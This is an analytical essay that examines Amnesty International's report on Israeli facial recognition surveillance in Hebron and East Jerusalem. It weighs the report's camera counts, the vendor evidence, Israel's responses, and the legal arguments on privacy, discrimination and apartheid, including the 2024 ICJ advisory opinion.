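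Amnesty also described its survey as covering 10 square kilometres of East Jerusalem. The Old City measures only about 0.9 square kilometres, so most of that area must lie outside the walls, and two walks could not have covered it. If the routes totalled four kilometres and the researchers could see every camera within 25 metres on either side, they would have surveyed 0.2 square kilometres, or 2% of the area. They also followed major routes to and through the Old City, and cameras are probably denser on those routes than on side streets, so the estimate should not be applied to all 10 square kilometres.

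The count in Wadi Hilweh, part of Silwan just south of the Old City, is more careful. The Tampere University researchers repeatedly walked the main roads and alleys between 2021 and early 2023, and photographed each camera close up and in its surroundings. Ariel Caine, one of the researchers, told Amnesty International that the number of cameras had risen from 60 in 2008 to 243 in December 2022. The 2008 figure comes from a Peace Now survey, so some of the difference may reflect a more thorough search, but a fourfold rise is too large to dismiss. Caine found that the cameras had spread along with the settlement and the routes in and out of it.

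Siyam puts the number of cameras in Wadi Hilweh at more than 500, twice the survey's figure. He may have included cameras inside settlers' compounds that researchers could not see from the street, or he may have drawn the neighbourhood's boundary more widely. Amnesty prints both numbers without explaining the difference. The survey's figure is better to use because the researchers recorded each camera they counted.

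### Protest under the cameras

In July 2017, Palestinians objected to cameras at Al-Aqsa even though they replaced metal detectors, a more obvious form of control. Israel had installed the detectors at the entrances after attackers shot dead two police officers at the site. Many Muslims refused to walk through them and prayed outside. When Israel switched to cameras, the police promised "full respect for the public and its privacy", as reported in The Forward's *Israel Police*, to counter rumours that the devices could see through clothing. The sit-in continued until Israel removed the cameras too. One protester told Amnesty International that the cameras served the same purpose as the detectors but were less visible.

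Young Palestinians regularly met and protested on the steps of the Damascus Gate, particularly from 2011 to 2017. In February 2018 Israel built a checkpoint with a watchtower there. A Palestinian journalist said protests had since become much less common, except in April and May 2021, because people know that cameras will record their faces. Even if the police do not detain protesters on the spot, officers may arrest them later or ban them from Al-Aqsa.

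Cameras probably contributed to this decline, but Amnesty's evidence does not isolate their effect. The police had also charged protesters with horses, fired stun grenades and beaten people at the gate, and the new watchtower put armed officers above the steps. Large crowds still gathered in 2021, when the cameras were already in place, so the cameras may discourage small, everyday protests more than mass ones.

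People who were not protesting also changed their habits. Neda, a recent graduate, used to drink coffee at the gate most afternoons. She told Amnesty International that by May 2022 going there took as much effort as joining a protest, and that the police had arrested friends of hers just for being in the area. She would feel this pressure whether or not the cameras could recognise her, because she knew the police were watching.

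Residents of Sheikh Jarrah and Silwan said surveillance became more oppressive after the police crackdown of May 2021. Jerusalem's mayor later ordered more cameras for Sheikh Jarrah to "deter and capture violent actors", according to Israel National News, and municipal staff planned them with the police. Siyam said officers in Silwan often held back during a protest and returned days later to arrest people they had identified from footage. The police could have used facial recognition to identify them, but an officer who knew the neighbourhood and had time to watch the recordings could have done the same.

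On 28 July 2021, young people in Silwan burned a pole carrying cameras in Bir Ayub. Sara, who lives nearby, said the cameras could see into her home, so she had to stay fully dressed near the windows. Life became much easier after the fire. Others in Silwan hang black blinds or never open their windows.

### Hikvision and TKH

Amnesty identified cameras by their branding and by comparing their shapes with manufacturers' product pictures. This is a reasonable way to find out who made a camera, though similar models can share a casing. It doesn't show where the video goes, so Amnesty describes only a risk that the police use Hikvision and TKH products with Mabat 2000. The risk is higher for a camera on a police tower than for one on the wall of a settler's house.

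Hikvision, a Chinese company, had the larger presence. In May 2022 Amnesty's researchers saw dozens of its cameras in and around the Old City, including on a surveillance tower and on homes occupied by settlers. The Tampere researchers recorded at least 37 more in Silwan, some run by the police and others by settlers.

Most of the models that Amnesty matched belong to Hikvision's DeepinView range, which the company advertises as capable of facial recognition with 90% accuracy, a figure that doesn't come from a test in Jerusalem. Another model, an AcuSense camera on settlers' homes, can tell people from vehicles, which is much simpler than telling one person from another. Amnesty notes that this camera's pictures are sharp enough for separate recognition software to use. A settler with suitable equipment could in principle recognise neighbours' faces without any link to the police.

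Hikvision's Israeli distributor, HVI Security Solutions, says that police and security forces throughout the country use its products. It also says it has more than 40% of the video surveillance import market, so Hikvision cameras are probably on private buildings as well.

TKH Security is a Dutch company whose parent also owns the Grundig security brand. Amnesty found a TKH camera on police-operated equipment near the Damascus Gate, which is the strongest link between either company and the police in Jerusalem. The researchers saw Grundig cameras in the Armenian Quarter, near a bazaar and on a surveillance tower. One TKH model is designed mainly to read licence plates, and another records in 4K, which gives software more detail to analyse.

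In July 2017 TKH named Mal-Tech, a supplier to the Israeli army and police, as its official distributor in Israel. TKH told Amnesty International in February 2023 that it had "not done any business with Mal-Tech in the past few years". In that reply, TKH did not say when the sales ended or whether Mal-Tech had sold the police the cameras that Amnesty saw. Mal-Tech did not answer Amnesty's letters. In 2024 the Dutch investor ASN pressured TKH as well.

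## How have the Israeli authorities answered, and does the charge of apartheid hold?

The Israeli army was most open about its surveillance in Hebron before journalists had taken much notice of it. In a November 2020 web article, quoted by Amnesty International, it described an operations room that had become a "multi-sensor military intelligence system" and a programme for finding unusual events in the city and managing them from start to finish. The army also advertised that soldiers could identify individuals, but did not say whether they would do so by face. The article therefore confirms that there were sensors in the streets, but not that the army used facial recognition.

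### The official record

A year later the army was more guarded. When The Washington Post asked about the surveillance programme in November 2021, the army replied that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of its efforts to improve Palestinians' "quality of life". It said it could not comment on operational capabilities. It gave much the same answer to reporters who asked about Blue Wolf by name, according to The Express Tribune's *Israel using facial recognition surveillance in Palestinian city*. The army did not deny anything the soldiers had described. In December 2021 the Israeli press reported on an instructional video about the app, which Amnesty treats as official acknowledgement that Blue Wolf exists.

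Israel Hayom (2021), an Israeli newspaper, reported that the app compares faces with a database of "suspected terrorist operatives". If so, most residents would have little to fear from a scan. But soldiers said they photographed passers-by to fill the database, and Wolf Pack is meant to hold records on every Palestinian in the West Bank.

The army answered Amnesty's report in a statement to The New York Times, also carried in The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. It said it conducts "necessary security and intelligence operations" and makes significant efforts to minimise harm to Palestinians' routine activity. Asked about facial recognition, it said that "naturally" it could not refer to its capabilities, almost the same answer it gave in 2021. The army thus accepted that its operations can disrupt daily life, but it did not say whether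 Red Wolf exists, whose faces the system stores or what happens to someone it fails to recognise.

Armies often refuse to discuss intelligence methods, so this army's refusal is not an admission. It also declined to discuss its contracts in November 2026, after the reports about Amazon. The police have disclosed even less about the Old City.

The government has meanwhile tried to give the police explicit power to use facial recognition cameras in public places. In September 2023 the Ministerial Committee for Legislation, which decides whether the governing coalition will back a bill, approved a draft law to do this. Ministers presented it as a response to a surge in killings in Israel's Arab communities. A bill must still pass three readings in the Knesset after the committee approves it. This one would apply in East Jerusalem, where Israel enforces its civil law, but not at Hebron's checkpoints,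 where the army governs by military order.

The bill gives some support to Gan-Mor's view that the police had no authority to use facial recognition, since a government sure that they had it would have had less need for a new law. The Tel Aviv judge's ruling on municipal cameras also gives that view some support.

### Thirteen days to reply

Amnesty International first wrote to the Israeli state on 19 April 2023, 13 days before it published, and had received no answer when the report came out. It gave the companies much longer to respond, writing to TKH 97 days before publication and to Hikvision 67 days before.

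Amnesty says it avoided contact with officials because the research was sensitive, details might leak and its researchers might be put at risk. These were good reasons during the fieldwork, because the researchers had to pass Israeli checkpoints to reach witnesses and Israel had denounced Amnesty's apartheid report only three months before they arrived. The reasons are weaker for the spring of 2023. Amnesty's last dated interviews took place on 5 February, so it could have sent the army detailed questions after them and still allowed almost three months to reply before publication.

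Amnesty probably lost little information because of the delay, judging by what the army told reporters. But persistence sometimes works. TKH was at first vague about when it had stopped dealing with its Israeli distributor, but after further letters it gave an exact date, 28 August 2019. The army might have corrected a specific claim, such as what happens to people whose faces are not in the database, even while refusing to discuss the system as a whole. Amnesty's report says that Red Wolf "may deny them entry", whereas its press release says that they "will be denied passage". An official reply could have exposed the difference before publication.

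### Which treaties apply?

Israel disputes that the treaties Amnesty relies on apply to its conduct in the West Bank. It is a party to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians under occupation, but it regards the territory as "disputed" rather than occupied, so it holds that the convention does not formally apply. It says it voluntarily observes the convention's "humanitarian provisions" but does not list them. It has also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the international convention against racial discrimination, but holds that neither binds it in the occupied territories.

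The International Court of Justice rejected these arguments in 2004, and the UN committees that monitor the treaties have also rejected them. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant, holds that a state owes these rights to anyone within its "power or effective control", even abroad. A soldier who decides whether a resident of H2 may go home plainly has that kind of control. Israel's position is legally weak, but it matters in practice because Israel does not accept the standard by which Amnesty judges it.

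### Privacy and security

The covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. Amnesty International sets out the usual test, under which an interference is lawful only if it is based on a clear and public law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

The law must state when the authorities may watch people, who may see the data, how long the authorities will keep it and how people can complain. Amnesty explains this requirement at length but does not apply it to Red Wolf in its findings chapter, even though this may be the simplest part of the case to make. Neither the army nor Amnesty has pointed to a published rule on whose face the army may store at a checkpoint or when it must delete the picture. West Bank Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court, although an activist in Hebron told Amnesty that they "can't go to court" to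 change how the system works. Without published rules, a petitioner would have trouble showing that a soldier had broken one.

Security is a legitimate aim in Hebron, where Palestinians have repeatedly attacked soldiers and settlers since the stabbings of 2015. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered a lockdown of the West Bank after the checkpoint shooting of 23 October 2026, according to The National's *Netanyahu orders West Bank lockdown after Hebron checkpoint shooting* (2026). In eNCA's *West Bank Palestinians 'exhausted' by omnipresent Israeli surveillance*, Shai Cohen, a 23-year-old settler, said that the cameras around the city help settlers feel safe.

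Palestinians say the cameras do not protect them in the same way. The Hebron activist Issa Amro complained that the authorities did not seem to use the technology to find Israelis who attack Palestinians, The Times of Israel reported.

Amnesty International argues that the security justification is illegitimate because the settlers' presence is illegal. As stated, this goes too far. Amnesty's own legal chapter says that a state must protect everyone under its control from violence, and settlers do not lose their right to life by living somewhere unlawfully. A better argument is that Israel could protect the settlers by moving them out of Hebron, which would restrict Palestinians far less than keeping them under surveillance indefinitely.

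To show that face recognition is necessary, Israel would have to explain what it adds to the metal detectors, identity cards and soldiers already at the checkpoint. It can find only people the authorities already suspect, whereas a metal detector can find a knife on someone with no record. The commander who described the software had never seen it flag anyone for arrest, because wanted people crossed elsewhere. This suggests that the system catches few attackers, though it could still have some value if it forces wanted people onto slower or riskier routes. Israel has not published figures on arrests or prevented attacks that would settle the matter. The October shooting shows that serving at checkpoints is dangerous, but not whether face recognition makes it safer.

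The army's point about quality of life has some basis, since the commander said facial recognition could shorten the crossing. But the checkpoint itself causes most of the waiting, and a camera that compared each face with the holder's own card might save much of the same time without searching a database of everyone else.

Amnesty does not weigh these benefits against the harm, because it rejects one-to-many recognition in all cases. Not all courts have agreed. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that a South Wales police force had acted unlawfully in scanning crowds for people on a watch list, partly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. But it did not find the interference with privacy disproportionate.

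Red Wolf would probably fail a case-by-case test too. The Welsh police searched for a limited list of people and immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who did not match. At Hebron's checkpoints, soldiers add unknown faces to the database, and residents pass the cameras every day because they have no other way home. A reader can therefore conclude that Red Wolf violates the right to privacy without accepting Amnesty's absolute rule.

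### Discrimination and movement

The discrimination argument is strongest in Hebron. The army's databases cover only Palestinians, and settlers in the same part of the city use other roads and do not have to cross the checkpoints. Two people living a few hundred metres apart are therefore treated differently, regardless of what either has done.

The argument is harder to apply to East Jerusalem. Cameras in the Old City's alleys film Jewish Israelis and tourists as well as Palestinians, and the police received driving-licence photographs of licence holders of every background, although Amnesty International writes that intrusive surveillance in the occupied territories does not apply to Israeli citizens. To prove discrimination there, Amnesty would need to rely on where the police put cameras and whom they use them to stop or arrest. It has some evidence of this, such as the spread of cameras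 as the settlement in Silwan grew, but it cannot cite a database that holds only Palestinians.

International law allows, and sometimes requires, an occupying power to treat its own nationals differently from the occupied population. Amnesty accepts this rule but says it does not cover differences that are meant to maintain apartheid or that contribute to war crimes. That reply is partly circular, because it relies on the conclusion of apartheid to support the finding of discrimination, and that finding is part of the case for apartheid. Amnesty also argues, without assuming apartheid, that a security measure must respond to a specific threat and that enrolling every resident, including schoolchildren and the elderly, does not.

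Amnesty finds that "Red Wolf and the checkpoints it serves" together violate the right to free movement, but nearly all the evidence concerns the checkpoints. The covenant lets states restrict movement for national security, though the Human Rights Committee says that restriction must not become the norm and free movement the exception. In the closed part of H2, restriction has largely become the norm. Israel created these restrictions with closure orders, barriers and soldiers. Red Wolf may make them easier to enforce and harder to escape, but no one has measured by how much.

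### From discrimination to apartheid

The Apartheid Convention of 1973 and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, define apartheid as a crime against humanity. In essence, it consists of inhumane acts committed within, and intended to maintain, an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another. Severe discrimination alone does not meet this definition. Israel has not joined either treaty, but Amnesty argues that the prohibition binds every state through customary law. Israel is, however, a party to the racial discrimination convention, whose Article 3 prohibits apartheid without defining it.

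The surveillance evidence bears mainly on one part of the definition of apartheid, the inhumane acts. The Apartheid Convention's list of these acts includes measures that deny a racial group basic freedoms, such as freedom of movement, and Amnesty says that facial recognition contributes to such acts. For the rest of the definition, Amnesty relies on its 2022 report, in which it argued that Jewish Israelis and Palestinians are racial groups in the legal sense, that Israel's laws and policies form a single regime of domination, and that Israel intends to maintain it. The Hebron research is unlikely to persuade readers who found the 2022 report unconvincing.

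Israel rejects the charge entirely. When the 2022 report came out, Yair Lapid, then foreign minister, said Amnesty was repeating lies spread by terrorist organisations. The United States and Germany also rejected the label. Israel's defenders point out that its Arab citizens vote and sit in parliament. They say the rules in the West Bank differ because of citizenship and an unresolved armed conflict, not race. The racial discrimination convention does exempt distinctions between citizens and non-citizens.

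Amnesty answers that the law defines a racial group largely by how people identify and how the perpetrators see them, and that racial discrimination includes discrimination by descent and by national or ethnic origin. This is a good answer to the claim that the conflict is merely national. The argument about Arab citizens is harder for Amnesty to dismiss, because it also accuses Israel of apartheid inside Israel's own borders. That argument is much weaker in Hebron, where the Palestinians under military rule cannot vote for the government that commands the soldiers.

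The main dispute is about intent. Amnesty International has no order or official statement showing that the army installed Red Wolf to dominate Palestinians. It infers that purpose from the overall pattern of measures, which last for decades, fall on a whole population and favour the settlements. It says some have "absolutely no reasonable basis in security", but concedes that others may have begun with legitimate security aims. In its 2022 analysis, it concluded that the intent to dominate far outweighed genuine security considerations.

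In its press release Amnesty goes further and calls the surveillance part of a "deliberate attempt" to make life hostile for Palestinians and reduce their numbers in strategic areas. Residents of Silwan understandably believe this, but they cannot know what the officials who ordered the cameras intended. The soldiers' accounts are better evidence of intent. They describe orders to use Blue Wolf as a way of "demonstrating" the army's presence, which suggests that the army wanted to intimidate people as well as identify attackers. Intimidation could serve domination, but an army might also use it as a crude way to deter violence.

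A security motive doesn't by itself defeat the charge. A government may intend to keep one group in control of another because it believes its own people will be safer that way. The legal definition requires an intention to maintain the regime, but domination need not be the ultimate goal. That intention is hard to establish from conduct alone, because the same checkpoint would exist with or without it.

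### The Court's 2024 opinion

In its advisory opinion of 19 July 2024, the International Court of Justice supported much, but not all, of Amnesty's argument. It found that Israel's restrictions on Palestinians' movement amounted to prohibited discrimination. It also held that the need to protect settlers could not justify treating Palestinians differently, because the settlements themselves are unlawful. This is close to Amnesty's argument about Hebron, though the Court assessed Israel's policies across the occupied territory and did not rule on facial recognition.

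The Court found that Israel's laws and measures breach Article 3 of the racial discrimination convention, under which states condemn "racial segregation and apartheid" and undertake to eradicate both. It reasoned that they maintain a "near-complete separation" between settlers and Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. It did not say whether the breach was segregation, apartheid or both.

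In their individual opinions, the judges differed on whether Israel's conduct amounted to apartheid. Nawaf Salam, the Court's president, concluded that it did. Dire Tladi of South Africa read the Court's Article 3 finding as an acceptance that Israel had breached the prohibition of apartheid. Georg Nolte of Germany read the finding as leaving the question open, and was not persuaded that the material before the Court proved the special intent that apartheid requires. The judges did not vote separately on the Article 3 finding, so it is not known how many held each view.

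The opinion is not binding, and Netanyahu rejected it, saying that Jews are not occupiers in their own land. Still, it is the most authoritative statement of the law on these questions. The claim that Israel unlawfully segregates Palestinians from settlers therefore no longer depends on Amnesty, and Hebron, with its separate roads and checkpoints for one population, is among the clearest examples. The charge of apartheid is plausible, and some of the Court's judges support it, but it still depends on an inference about intent that the Court as a whole did not make. Red Wolf adds to the evidence of harm on which the charge rests but does little to settle the question of intent.

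### What became of the recommendations

Amnesty International asked Israel to stop using facial recognition to identify Palestinians in the occupied territories, to investigate and remedy the violations it had caused, to lift the closures and to halt all settlement activity. Instead, H2 now has more constantly staffed checkpoints than in 2019, and Israel has taken over planning for settler property in the city. In 2024, visitors to Hebron still reported cameras that identify people by their faces.

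Amnesty wanted other states to ban one-to-many facial recognition at home, to stop their companies from supplying surveillance technology that Israel could use to maintain apartheid, and to suspend arms transfers to Israel. The European Union's AI Act introduced a partial ban in February 2025, which prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a missing person. The act does not stop European companies from selling the technology abroad, including to the Israeli police. Some governments have restricted arms exports. Britain suspended about 30 licences in September 2024, but it did so because of the war in Gaza, not because of surveillance in the West Bank.

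Amnesty also called on the UN General Assembly to support a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and to revive the Special Committee against Apartheid, which the Assembly had created in 1962 to pressure South Africa. In September 2024, in response to the Court's opinion, the Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel end its unlawful presence in the occupied territory within 12 months. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to propose a mechanism for following up Israel's breaches of Article 3, a more modest step than reviving the committee. It did not call for a ban on facial recognition. Israeli soldiers were still at Hebron's checkpoints when the deadline passed in September 2025.
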